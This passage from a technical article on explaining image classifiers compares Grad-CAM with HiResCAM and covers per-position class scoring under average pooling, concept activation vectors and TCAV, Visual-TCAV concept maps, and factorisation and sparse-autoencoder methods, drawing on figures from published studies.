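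Draelos and Carin next compared the heatmaps with the outlines of the objects. They chose the best threshold for each method, class and network, then calculated the IoU between the thresholded heatmap and the outline. Grad-CAM scored 31.8% overall and HiResCAM 29.1% on the ResNet-34 variant. The scores were closer on the DenseNet variant, at 29.4% and 28.9%. Some classes showed larger gaps. Grad-CAM led by 8 points on sofas with the ResNet-34 variant, while HiResCAM led by 6 points on birds with the DenseNet variant.

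Finally, they showed crowd workers the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps for 250 image-class pairs, without saying which was which. Five workers answered three questions about each pair. They chose the Grad-CAM map more often than the HiResCAM map as smoother or rounder for all 20 classes, as more focused on the object for 18, and as bigger for 16. The clearest exception on size was potted plants, for which 68% of answers called the HiResCAM map bigger and 22% the Grad-CAM map.

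These results suggest that averaging the gradient tends to spread the highlighted area over more of the object. That makes Grad-CAM the better starting point for outlining objects when there are no outlines to train on, but the extra area may not have contributed to the score.

### Why overlap with the object doesn't measure correctness

Draelos and Carin argue that nobody should judge an explanation by its overlap with an object, because the network may not have used the object. Grad-CAM's higher IoU scores therefore don't show that its explanations are more accurate. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct heatmap highlights the tracks and has a low IoU. A heatmap that covers the train has a high IoU but hides the network's reliance on the tracks, which is the problem the analyst needed to find. Asking people whether a heatmap "looks right" has the same flaw. People also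 can't draw the correct heatmap by hand, because they would have to know already what the network used.

The argument also applies to evidence in HiResCAM's favour. Draelos and Carin show two chest scans in which a network predicts lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlights the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall. The reason to prefer HiResCAM has to be its relation to the score, not that it highlights the relevant organ, since a badly trained network could have used the heart.

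Draelos and Carin suggest that when an explanation method is known to be correct, its IoU can be used to judge the network instead of the method. They take their own low scores as a sign that the networks partly relied on background. This is plausible, but a low IoU is poor evidence for it. IoU is also low when a network recognises dogs by their heads, since the head is a small part of the outline, or when a heatmap is too coarse to follow an edge. The share of positive evidence that lies outside the outline would measure reliance on background more directly, because evidence from the head would count as inside.

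They also claim that only a proof can show whether a method is faithful. That is too strict for networks outside the guarantee, where no proof exists. Analysts can still test faithfulness there by changing the highlighted pixels and measuring how the output changes, although such tests have their own biases.

### Later comparisons

Cai gives a theoretical reason to prefer HiResCAM. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides a team's result among its members by averaging what each member adds across every order in which they could join. Cai treats positions as the members and the class score as the result. If the network is approximated as linear around the current image, the Shapley value of a position is its gradient times its activation, summed over filters, which is the HiResCAM value before the ReLU. Grad-CAM lacks this property, but it may be less sensitive to noisy gradients because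 it averages them.

Grad-CAM did slightly better in the experiments. Cai tested both methods on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using networks that included VGG-16, for which the two methods differ. One test multiplies the image by the heatmap, so that only the highlighted part stays visible, and measures how much the probability of the predicted class drops. Another test removes the highlighted part instead.

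| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop when keeping the highlighted part (lower is better) | 22.67% | 25.07% |
| Average drop when removing it (higher is better) | 38.68% | 35.66% |
| Size of the highlighted part | 30.06% | 27.90% |

Larger maps score better on both tests, since keeping more of the image preserves more evidence and removing more destroys more. Grad-CAM's maps were larger, which may explain its lead. HiResCAM scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM, 78.39 against 78.14, on a combined measure that penalises map size. Cai warns that Fake-CAM, a meaningless method that highlights every pixel except one, gets nearly perfect results on several such measures.

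Qiu and colleagues avoided the problem of size by keeping the same share of pixels for every method. They kept the half of each image that the heatmap ranked highest, blurred the rest and measured the average drop for 2,000 ImageNet images. They also took the maps from earlier layers of VGG-16, where the grids are larger:

| Layer | Grid | Grad-CAM | Layer-CAM | FG-Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
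| Fourth pooling layer | 14 by 14 | 44.53% | 24.25% | 18.69% |
| Third pooling layer | 28 by 28 | 72.89% | 27.32% | 19.55% |
| Second pooling layer | 56 by 56 | 83.80% | 30.76% | 19.65% |

Layer-CAM multiplies gradients and activations at each position, like HiResCAM, but first discards negative gradients. Qiu and colleagues' method, FG-Grad-CAM, runs Grad-CAM on the last layer and then traces each position's contribution back to the earlier positions that produced it. Grad-CAM became nearly useless on the larger grids, while Layer-CAM and FG-Grad-CAM changed much less. This fits the idea that a single weight per filter is a worse approximation in early layers, where an edge filter may respond to the object in one place and to the background in another. The comparison with Layer-CAM doesn't isolate the effect of averaging gradients, because Layer-CAM also discards the negative ones.

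Discarding negative gradients causes a problem that this test may miss. Cai argues that Layer-CAM and similar methods tend to highlight whatever is in the foreground, even for a class to which the network assigns a very low probability. A simple check is to compute the map for a class that isn't in the photograph. If the map for "orchid" still covers the cat, it probably shows where the main object is rather than what supports the class.

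The neater heatmap was also the worse one in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), which compared Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++. The Grad-CAM++ maps closely followed the signer's fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. Keeping only the highlighted region reduced the predicted class's probability by an average of 97% for Grad-CAM++ and 54% for Grad-CAM. The larger area gives Grad-CAM an advantage here too, but it also did better when pixels were removed or restored in order of importance, in tests that depend less on area.

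No method is best on every measure. *DD-CAM* (2026), which searches for a minimal set of units that preserves the network's decision, reports a combined score of 0.8087 on three convolutional networks with linear heads. The older Score-CAM scored slightly higher (0.8103) but highlighted larger regions and needed 2.4 times as much computation. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) likewise concludes that no single way of weighting the maps guarantees faithfulness, high resolution, low computation and applicability to any model at once.

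### Scoring every class at every position

CAM shows the evidence for one class at a time, so the analyst has to choose the class first. For GAP with a linear head, the network can score all classes at every position at no real extra cost. Because the mean of a constant is the constant itself, $b_k$ can move inside the average, and the order of the sums doesn't matter:

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_c w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}A_c(i,j) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\Big(b_k + \sum_c w_{kc}\,A_c(i,j)\Big).$$

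The expression in brackets is the head applied to a single position vector. Writing it as $Z_k(i,j)$ gives

$$z_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} Z_k(i,j).$$

The image's logits are therefore the logits at each position, averaged over all positions. The full set of $Z_k(i,j)$, called the *dense readout*, contains 1,000 scores at each of 49 positions for ResNet-50. Each class's grid is its CAM plus the constant $b_k$, which matters now because we are comparing scores between classes at the same position, and $b_k$ can differ between classes.

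The identity holds for logits but not for probabilities, because converting logits to probabilities is nonlinear. It also fails when the head is nonlinear. Suppose a head subtracts 3 from its input and applies a ReLU, and a filter has activations of 0 and 4 at two positions. The mean activation is 2, so the head outputs 0 after pooling. Applied to each position separately, the head outputs 0 and 1, which average to 0.5.

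The dense readout also shows why the network scored one class above another. Subtracting one class's grid from the other's gives a map whose mean is exactly the difference between their logits. A map of one class alone can highlight regions that support both. In one of Cai's examples, Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" also highlights a boxer dog in the same photo. Taking the gradient of the class's probability instead of its logit helps because, as Cai proves, it is equivalent to subtracting the other classes' maps. But the resulting map vanishes when the network is almost certain, as with an axolotl that ResNet-18 recognised with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Subtracting the logit grids avoids that problem.

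### How averaging hides a local detection

Earlier sections showed how averaging dilutes one filter's response to a small object, and the same arithmetic applies to class scores. Suppose the true class scores 10 at one of 49 positions and 0 at the others, while a rival scores 0.5 everywhere. The logits are

$$z_{\text{true}} = \frac{10}{49} \approx 0.20, \qquad z_{\text{rival}} = 0.5.$$

The network predicts the rival class, although the true class has by far the highest score anywhere in the image. To win, the true class would need a score above 24.5 at one position or, for example, 10 at each of three positions. The pooled values show only that the true class had weak overall support, while the dense readout shows strong support in one place.

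A class can also have the highest logit without scoring highest at any position. Suppose an image has three positions. Class A scores 5 at each, and three other classes each score 6 at a different position and 0 elsewhere. Averaging over positions gives class A a logit of 5 and each of the others a logit of 2. A picture that shows only the top class in each cell would leave the network's correct answer unexplained, so the analyst needs the scores as well as the labels.

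Karjauv connects this to *multiple-instance learning*, in which each training label applies to a "bag" of items and the individual items have no labels. Here the image is the bag, the position vectors are the items, and the network averages their scores. During training, every position's score therefore gets the same correction. If the label is "spider", training raises the "spider" score on the web and the leaves as well as on the spider. If the network took the maximum instead, training would raise only the highest score. Averaging may be one reason classifiers learn to associate backgrounds with classes.

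### What the dense readout finds in trained networks

Karjauv applied the dense readout to five networks trained on ImageNet and used the bounding boxes that come with its validation images. A cell of the grid counts as part of the object if it overlaps a box. The results, in percent, were:

| Network | Image accuracy, one guess | Image accuracy, five guesses | Right class in at least one object cell | Object cells with the right class |
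|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 95.1 | 94.3 | 33.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 58.3 |
| Swin | 83.1 | 96.4 | 94.2 | 75.2 |
| MaxViT | 84.7 | 96.9 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

All five networks detected the right class somewhere on the object in over 90% of images. The gap between detecting the right class in some cell and classifying the whole image correctly was much larger on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers misclassify. ResNet-50 classified only 7.2% of these images correctly, but it ranked the right class first in at least one cell for 38.9%. Karjauv concludes that many errors on ImageNet-A arise when the network averages the grid cells, which still contain evidence for the right class.

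Part of that gap arises because the ordinary classifier gets one guess per image, while the grid gets up to 49. The table shows how much extra guesses help without any information about position. On ImageNet, five guesses from the pooled scores succeed more often than the object cells do for every network. On ImageNet-A, five guesses raise ResNet-50 from 7.2% to 24.8%, more than halfway to 38.9%.

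Karjauv doesn't report how often the right class would appear in at least one cell by chance. If each of 49 cells picked one of 1,000 classes at random, the right one would appear in

$$1 - \Big(\frac{999}{1000}\Big)^{49} \approx 4.8\%$$

of images. This is probably too low as a baseline, since a network's wrong guesses tend to suit the scene. The closest control in the study hides the object and checks whether its class still comes top somewhere in the background. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it did so in 28.7% of images, and for the other networks in 25% to 38%. The rise from 28.7% to 94.3% suggests that the visible object matters a great deal, although the two figures come from different cells. ImageNet-A has no bounding boxes, so it has no matching control, and 38.9% is hard to interpret without one.

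Two easily computed baselines would help. One is to give each image the label of another image and count how often that label appears in the grid. Because this uses the real grids, it accounts for how many classes each one contains and how similar neighbouring cells are. The other is to count the distinct classes in the grid and check whether the right class is among that many of the top pooled scores. If the grid contains twelve classes and the right one is usually among the top twelve pooled scores, the positions have added little.

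The share of object cells with the right class is a stricter measure, since extra cells don't make it easier to score well. ResNet-50 scores 33.7%, far above the 0.1% expected from random guesses but well below the 94.3% it gets when one correct cell is enough. Swin and MaxViT score much higher, but they also predict the object's class somewhere in the background in about 90% of images. With the object hidden, that falls to 36% for Swin and 38% for MaxViT. Both networks use attention, which can carry information about the object into background cells, so their high scores are weaker evidence of where the object is.

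### Tests with several objects

Karjauv next used COCO, whose photographs often contain several of 80 kinds of object. Karjauv froze backbones that had already learned general image features and trained only linear heads, using pooled features and one randomly chosen label per image. When applied at each position, the heads gave the right class in at least one object cell in 51% to 94% of images.

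The problem of multiple chances is worse here because there are fewer classes and some grids are larger. With 80 classes, random guesses in 49 cells would include the right one 46% of the time. Hiding the object is also a less reassuring control here. For DINOv2, the best network, the class appeared in at least one object cell in 93.5% of images and still appeared in the background in 77.1% after the object was hidden. Accuracy over individual object cells, again a more informative measure, was 69.0% for DINOv2, while random guessing would give little more than 1%.

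A synthetic test provides the clearest evidence. Karjauv generated images with three to five symbols from 20 classes and used one of the visible symbols, picked at random, as the only label for training. Even a network that recognises every symbol can't know which one the label refers to, so its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{3}\Big(\frac13+\frac14+\frac15\Big) \approx 26.1\%.$$

A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached an image-level accuracy of only about 26%, but its dense readout correctly identified a symbol in 94% of the cells that contained one. Random guessing would be right in about 5% of those cells, or slightly more where symbols share a cell. The network had learned to recognise and locate individual symbols from incomplete labels, which its image-level accuracy did not show.

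However, good image-level accuracy doesn't guarantee good localisation. A small transformer also reached about 26%, but only 63% of its symbol cells were right, and this fell to 35.5% with further training. Karjauv attributes the weaker result partly to a training recipe that wasn't tuned for transformers.

The type of head also affects localization. On ImageNet, replacing a ResNet-18's linear head with a three-layer one raised image accuracy slightly, from 70.5% to 71.4%, but cut the share of correct object cells from 52.8% to 16.3%. Karjauv suggests that the nonlinear head may rely on combinations of features that form only after pooling. Detection in at least one cell fell only from 87.3% to 83.4%, so using that measure alone would have missed most of the change.

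### Using the dense readout to find reliance on context

The dense readout also scores the background, so it can reveal when a network relies on an object's surroundings. With the object hidden, Swin still predicted "basketball" somewhere in the background in 96% of the images of that class, apparently because of the players and the court. An IoU score would treat evidence on the court as an error in the explanation, but the network may in fact use the court to recognise the class.

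However, the mask used to hide an object can itself change the predictions. In one photograph of a garden spider, ResNet-50 labelled the cells around the spider "spider web". When Karjauv covered the spider with a plain mask, some of those cells changed to "garden spider", as if the web alone were enough for that label. Karjauv then used an image generator to replace the spider with web, and the cells went back to "spider web". Adding the same mask to this spider-free image changed some of them to "garden spider" again, so the mask had caused the change. An analyst who hides an object should therefore also try filling in the background before concluding that the network relies on context.

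## Finding concepts with pooled, flattened and per-position activations

The dense readout scores only the classes that the network was trained to predict. The "zebra" grid for a photograph can show where the evidence for a zebra lies, but not whether the network detects stripes there. An analyst can train a concept activation vector (CAV) to look for a concept that isn't one of the classes. The CAV's meaning depends on whether the analyst flattens the feature maps, pools them or treats the vector at each position as a separate example.

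### From example images to a TCAV score

To train a CAV for "striped", the analyst records a layer's activations $a(x)$ for photographs of striped things and for random images, then fits a linear classifier so that

$$v\cdot a(x) + b > 0$$

for images with the concept and not for the others. The vector $v$, which is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, is the CAV.

A good CAV shows that the layer's activations differ when the concept is present. The later layers may still ignore that difference. *Testing with CAVs* (TCAV) checks this with a derivative. If $h_k$ is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the score of class $k$, then

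$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x))\cdot v$$

is positive when a small step along the CAV raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which this happens:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k = \frac{\lvert\{x\in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}\rvert}{\lvert X_k\rvert}.$$

If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign of each derivative counts, so a concept with a tiny effect on every image scores higher than one with a large effect on most of them.

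Any two sets of images produce some CAV, even if both sets are random. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* therefore repeats the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and tests whether the scores differ significantly from 0.5. It also sorts photographs by their similarity to the CAV to check what the CAV represents. Among images of stripes, pinstripes were the most similar to a CAV trained on pictures of CEOs, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits.

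TCAV breaks down at the last convolutional layer of a network with GAP and a linear head. The gradient there is $w_k/HW$ at every position and for every image. Writing $v(i,j)$ for the part of a flattened CAV that belongs to one position, the derivative becomes

$$S_k = \sum_{i,j}\frac{w_k}{HW}\cdot v(i,j) = w_k\cdot\bar v,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of those parts. The image $x$ has dropped out, so every photograph gives the same answer and the score can only be 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave this layer out of their tests for that reason. The formula also shows that any spatial pattern in the CAV makes no difference at this layer, since only its average matters.

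### Three inputs for the same layer

For a layer with 2,048 filters on a 7 by 7 grid, 100 example images give the classifier the following:

| Input | Weights | Samples | What the direction can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened maps | 100,352 | 100 | The concept in a particular part of the image |
| Pooled maps | 2,048 | 100 | The total amount of the concept, anywhere in the image |
| Position vectors | 2,048 | 4,900 | The concept at one position, wherever that is |

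Only the position vectors let a linear classifier detect that two features occur at the same position. In the earlier examples, image A shows a red striped triangle, and image B shows a red square and a striped circle. With a weight of 1 for each filter, the triangle's position vector (8, 8) scores 16, while the square and the circle score 8 each, so a threshold of 12 separates the triangle from the other two. After mean pooling, both images score 1.0. A flattened classifier has different weights at each position, so it may separate particular pairs of images. But if every object is equally likely to appear anywhere, its average score is the same for images like A as for images like B, because each score is the sum of one contribution from red and one from stripes.

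The more weights a linear classifier has, the more easily it can fit its training data whether or not it has found the concept. With $d$ weights and a constant, it can fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ points, as long as the points are affinely independent. With 70 concept images and 70 others, both the pooled and the flattened classifier could therefore reach 100% training accuracy on randomly assigned labels, so only accuracy on new images is evidence that either has found the concept.

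The number of images needed depends on the concept. For a small object that can appear anywhere, flattened maps need about 490 images to provide ten examples per position. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* used flattened maps with sets of 30 images from a search engine. Sets that small can work for a texture such as stripes, because each photograph may show it at most positions. For objects, a few dozen images are a more realistic starting point with pooled maps.

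Finding a concept with position vectors takes fewer images but more detailed labels. If an object covers five positions, 30 photographs with masks give 150 positive samples, though these are less informative than samples from 150 separate photographs because neighbouring positions are so similar. Without masks, the analyst has to copy the image's label to all 49 positions, and 44 of every 49 "positive" samples then show something else. Copying labels is therefore a poor choice for small objects, though it is reasonable for close-ups of a texture.

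### CAVs that depend on position

Nicolson and colleagues studied flattened CAVs trained on examples that share a location. They built a synthetic dataset called Elements, because with photographs it is rarely known which concepts a class depends on. Each image is 256 pixels wide and contains four objects, which vary in colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and location. The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures (solid, spotted and striped). Each class is a combination of two or three concepts, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and every such combination is included. To classify the images accurately, a network has to represent each concept and use it correctly.

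A second version of the dataset adds classes that depend on where an object is. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional layers on this version, then made sets of images for training CAVs. In the "striped" set, all four objects are striped and can be anywhere. In the "striped left" and "striped right" sets, striped objects appear only on the named side. The researchers couldn't move the objects in ImageNet photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges.

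To see which positions a CAV depends on, they reshaped it back into the layer's grid and took the $L_2$ norm over the filters at each position:

$$S(i,j) = \sqrt{\sum_{c} v_c(i,j)^2}.$$

A CAV's *spatial norms* are the norms of its weights over the filters at each position. A position with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to the TCAV derivative, regardless of the gradient there. Averaging the weights over the filters would be less informative, because large positive and negative weights could cancel even though both affect the derivative. But the norm doesn't show the direction of the effect, so a high value could come from weights that count against the concept.

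Averaged over many training runs, the spatial norms were nearly uniform for "striped" and "red" when the objects could be anywhere in the examples. For the left and right versions, the norms were high on the side where the objects had been and close to zero elsewhere. A researcher whose photographs mostly show the concept on one side can therefore end up with a CAV for "stripes on the left" labelled "stripes".

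Nicolson and colleagues then used this effect to test whether a network treats a concept differently in different places. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the TCAV scores were high for "striped", "triangle", "striped left" and "triangle left". The scores for "striped right" and "triangle right" often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. They conclude that the network isn't translation invariant for these concepts, which fits a class that depends on position. A missing effect on the right is weaker evidence than an opposite effect would be, since a test can miss a real effect. The appendix describes top and bottom versions for triangle classes and left and right versions for square classes, which doesn't match the name of this class.

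A pooled CAV cannot show whether a concept affects the class score differently at different positions. The later layers take whole feature maps as input, so to test a pooled CAV at an intermediate layer, the analyst has to add the same vector at every position. If a step towards "striped" raises the class score by 3 on the left and lowers it by 3 on the right, the two effects cancel, and the network appears insensitive to stripes.

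### What the average over training runs hides

Averaging spatial norms over many CAVs can make them look misleadingly uniform. Nicolson and colleagues made each CAV from the same striped photographs but a different set of random ones. When they plotted the norms of single CAVs from a late layer of ResNet-50, each had its own uneven pattern, which disappeared in the average.

A flattened CAV's dependence on position may do little harm to a TCAV score, which averages over many CAVs. It matters more if an analyst uses a single flattened CAV to sort photographs or change the network's activations, since that CAV may depend on position in a way that isn't clear from its label. Checking the CAV's norm at each position is a simple precaution.

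The spatial norms were also useful on real images. Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and trained CAVs for medical concepts and for possible confounders, such as dark corners left by a circular lens opening. The medical concepts had their highest norms in the centre, as expected in a dataset with centred lesions. "Dark corners" had high norms in the corners, at least in earlier layers. Position is part of the "dark corners" concept, so pooling would remove some of its meaning.

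"Dark borders", however, had high norms mainly at the top. They suspected that the examples were biased, so they trained new CAVs on randomly flipped copies. Accuracy improved and more of the TCAV scores became significant, but the norms stayed uneven. Flipping is an easy way to make the examples more balanced, although it would destroy a concept such as "striped left".

Storing positions does not help when two concepts occupy the same place. In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red. TCAV then gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles", although colour isn't part of that class. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think the network was unlikely to be using red. More probably, the CAVs for red and triangle had become similar. A mask can't separate the two concepts either, because it would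 cover the same pixels for both.

### Turning a pooled direction into a concept map

An analyst can still use a CAV trained on pooled examples to locate the concept in an image. The CAV has one weight per filter, and the vector at each position has one activation per filter, so the CAV can score each position. The grid of scores $v\cdot A(i,j)$ is a *concept map*. Its average is the pooled score, just as the average of the dense readout is the image's logit. Suppose the CAV gives the filter in the running example a weight of 2 and all other filters a weight of 0. Images 1 and 2 both have a pooled score of 1.0, but the concept map for image 1 has a single 16 in the corner, while the map for image 2 has eight 2s.

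The classifier's threshold doesn't transfer in the same way. With a threshold of 1.5 on the pooled score, image 3 passes with 2.0 and image 1 fails, although both maps have a peak of 16. The map therefore needs its own scale.

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, use this approach to find concepts in any convolutional layer. They don't train a classifier. Instead, they subtract the average activations of random images from those of the concept images, then average the result over the grid. Because these steps involve only sums and averages, pooling each image first would give exactly the same vector:

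$$p = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\big(\bar A^{+}(i,j) - \bar A^{-}(i,j)\big) = \bar A^{+}_{\text{pooled}} - \bar A^{-}_{\text{pooled}}.$$

Here $\bar A^{+}$ and $\bar A^{-}$ are the averages over the concept images and the random images. Treating each image's 49 position vectors as separate samples would give the same vector if they inherit the image's label. Position vectors help this method only when masks show which of them belong to the concept.

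Next, Visual-TCAV computes the concept map for a new image and sets negative values to zero. To make maps comparable across images, it rescales them with a lower and an upper bound that come from the example images. Each bound is the median, over the random or the concept images, of the map's *contraharmonic mean*:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} M(i,j)^2}{\sum_{i,j} M(i,j)}.$$

This is an average that gives high values more weight. For the three maps in the running example, it is 8, 1 and 8, so it reflects peak height much more than the ordinary mean does. Visual-TCAV sets values below the lower bound to 0 and values above the upper bound to 1.

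De Santis and colleagues tested how many examples this takes. They started with 120 images of stripes and 75 of church steeples, then removed images at random. With only 30 left, the estimated importance of each concept changed by less than 0.01 on average. They suggest using 30 to 50 images, but caution that they tested only two concepts in one layer of one network.

### How well the maps locate a concept

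To measure localisation, De Santis and colleagues needed images in which they knew where the concept was. They added coloured squares with a letter, of random size and in random places, to photographs of cucumbers (C), taxis (T) and zebras (Z), and trained a small network on them. They then compared the concept maps with the true locations, using a version of IoU that accepts values between 0 and 1. Averaged over the last three layers, with grids from 28 by 28 down to 7 by 7, the results for four ways of rescaling the map were:

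| Bounds based on | IoU, C | IoU, T | Mean activation without C | Mean activation without T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraharmonic mean | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Maximum | 0.46 | 0.44 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| Each map's own range | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.441 | 0.267 |

The first row is the standard method. Its moderate IoU scores don't necessarily mean that the maps are in the wrong place, because a map that covers exactly the right positions with a value of 0.5 instead of 1 would score 0.5. The very low activation on images without the letter is good evidence that the maps don't falsely detect the concept.

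Rescaling each map to its own range gives nearly the same IoU but also highlights regions in images without the letter. An analyst who looked only at images containing the letter would miss this. The mean probably does poorly because a small square barely raises the average of its map, so the upper bound is low and weak activity elsewhere looks strong.

The IoU for the letter Z was 0.00 because the network had not reliably learned that letter. It classified any image without a C or a T as a zebra. An empty concept map can therefore mean that the network doesn't distinguish the concept, even when a person can see it clearly.

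These letters are an easy test because each has a distinctive colour and sharp edges. On photographs, De Santis and colleagues measured importance but not localisation. For each concept, they removed from every position vector any component along the concept's direction above the usual level in random images, and recorded the class's logit. In a ResNet-50 variant, the average logit during removal was 14.2 for the concepts that Visual-TCAV ranked first and 18.9 for those it ranked third. The lower logit for the first-ranked concepts supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that the map is in the right place.

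Concept maps can also reveal a badly chosen set of examples. If every photograph of a boat includes water, the pooled CAV will give weight to filters that respond to water, and the map will extend over the water, although the pooled score alone would look normal.

### Factorising position vectors

CAVs require the analyst to choose the concepts in advance. *Matrix factorisation* instead looks for directions that recur among the position vectors, without concept labels. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, use it in a method called ICE. For 100 images of one class, a 7 by 7 by 2,048 layer and ten concepts, it works like this:

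1. Stack the position vectors of all the images as the rows of a matrix $V$. This gives 4,900 rows and 2,048 columns.
2. Find two smaller matrices without negative entries, $S$ with 4,900 rows and ten columns and $P$ with ten rows and 2,048 columns, that make the remainder $U$ in

$$V = SP + U$$

as small as possible.

3. Read each row of $P$ as a concept, meaning a direction with one weight per filter. Each row of $S$ then gives the strength of all ten concepts at one position of one image.
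4. Cut each column of $S$ into 100 pieces of 49 values and reshape every piece into a 7 by 7 heatmap.

The last step works only because the rows are still in their original order. A position vector records which filters were active at the same position, but it doesn't include that position's row and column in the feature map. If the analyst shuffles the stack without storing the coordinates, they can still find the same concepts but can no longer produce the heatmaps.

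Non-negative factorisation doesn't allow negative values, so concepts can only add to each other, as parts of an object do, and the method only works on activations taken after a ReLU. Principal component analysis allows negative values, and clustering assigns each position vector to a single concept. Zhang and colleagues compared all three by rebuilding the activations from the concepts and running the rest of the network on them. Principal component analysis had the highest fidelity, non-negative factorisation came close, and clustering was worst. Zhang and colleagues still prefer non-negative factorisation because people found its concepts easier to interpret.

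De Santis and colleagues place *CRAFT* (concept recursive activation factorization, 2023) among methods that typically cut patches from images of a class, run the patches through the network again and group their activations. The analyst knows where each patch came from, and pooling within a patch mixes only nearby features. However, cropping removes the patch's surroundings, which may change how the network responds to it.

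### Where averaging returns

Although ICE factorises individual positions, it averages the concept scores when it explains a prediction. For a network with GAP and a linear head, this loses nothing that the head uses. If $\bar S$ and $\bar U$ are the averages of one image's rows, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k = \bar S P w_k + \bar U w_k + b_k.$$

The vector $Pw_k$ gives the importance of each concept for the class and is the same for all images. The concepts explain all of the logit except $\bar U w_k$, which comes from the imperfect factorisation.

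The same average is harder to justify when a decision tree replaces the linear head. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree for CNN* describes TreeICE, a method that builds such a tree on ICE's concepts. Like the filter-based rules described earlier, a tree that receives one averaged score per concept can't distinguish a strong "wheel" response in one place from a faint one over half the image.

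Averaging can also lose the information about co-location that the factorisation preserved. If ICE finds "red" and "striped" as two concepts, each has the same average for the image of the red striped triangle as for the image of the square and circle. As with filters, combining the two heatmaps at each position before averaging keeps this information. For example, taking the smaller of the two values at each position gives an average of 0.5 for the triangle image and 0 for the image of the square and circle.

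ICE also uses averaged scores to choose the photographs that illustrate a concept. It will tend to choose ones in which the concept fills the frame, for the same reason that ranking images by a filter's mean favours textures and backgrounds. The heatmaps at least show which part of each photograph to look at.

### Activation atlases and sparse autoencoders

Other methods look for patterns across a whole training set. Storing every position vector would take too much space, so these methods have to sample positions, and the choice of sample affects what they can find.

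*Activation atlases*, introduced in 2019, use the activation vector from one position in each image. They place similar vectors near each other on a plane, average the vectors in each area and draw a picture of what the average represents. Using one position per image prevents a single photograph from contributing 49 similar vectors, but an object that occupies one position in 49 will appear in only about 20 samples from 1,000 photographs of it.

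A *sparse autoencoder* breaks each position vector $x$ into a small number of active *features*, chosen from a large learned set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the layer's activation space, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's strength, which is zero for most features at any one position. The aim is to separate the different things a single filter responds to, such as dog faces and car wheels.

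Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier that earlier researchers had studied filter by filter. Gorton trained them on activations from ten positions per image, sampling strongly active positions more often because most positions showed weakly activating background. Some of the features the autoencoders learned were curve detectors for orientations that no single filter covered. One filter that responded to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton made the autoencoders sparser, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, which suggests that the third was partly a product of the method. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples, so it doesn't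 show how often features are clearer than filters.

Sparsity can also make co-location easier to keep. The red striped triangle's position vector is (8, 8). An autoencoder could represent it with separate "red" and "striped" features at a strength of 8 each, 16 in total, or with a single "red and striped" feature in the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ at a strength of 11.3. Gorton's autoencoders penalise total strength, so they favour the combined feature if red striped things are common enough to justify one. If that feature activates only when the projection onto its direction exceeds 6, its strength is 11.3 − 6 = 5.3 at the triangle and 0 at the plain red square or the striped circle, whose projections are 5.7. Its average over the image still separates the two scenes because the autoencoder detected the combination before pooling.

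Bozoukov (2025) extended the approach to five later layers in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, using autoencoders that keep the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero. Bozoukov trained each autoencoder on about a billion position vectors, taking the ten with the highest norm from each image. Selecting positions this way saves computation but leaves out most of the background, so the features may miss the surroundings that a network uses to recognise a class.

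Some of Bozoukov's features seem to respond only to animals on the left or the right side of the picture, and others to animals facing left or right. The autoencoder never received any coordinates, so if the first group really does depend on location, the position vectors must contain information about it. This is plausible because large receptive fields and padding can both provide that information. But the evidence consists of example images and visualisations, in which a feature that detects an animal with empty space to its right could look like a detector for the left side.

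Storing each vector's row and column would allow a better test. These coordinates take two bytes per vector, compared with about 2,000 for a vector of 512 values. An analyst could then count how often a feature is active at each position, shift the photographs, and see whether the activity moves with the animal. The feature depends on position in the frame if it switches off when the animal crosses the middle, and on nearby content if it follows the animal.

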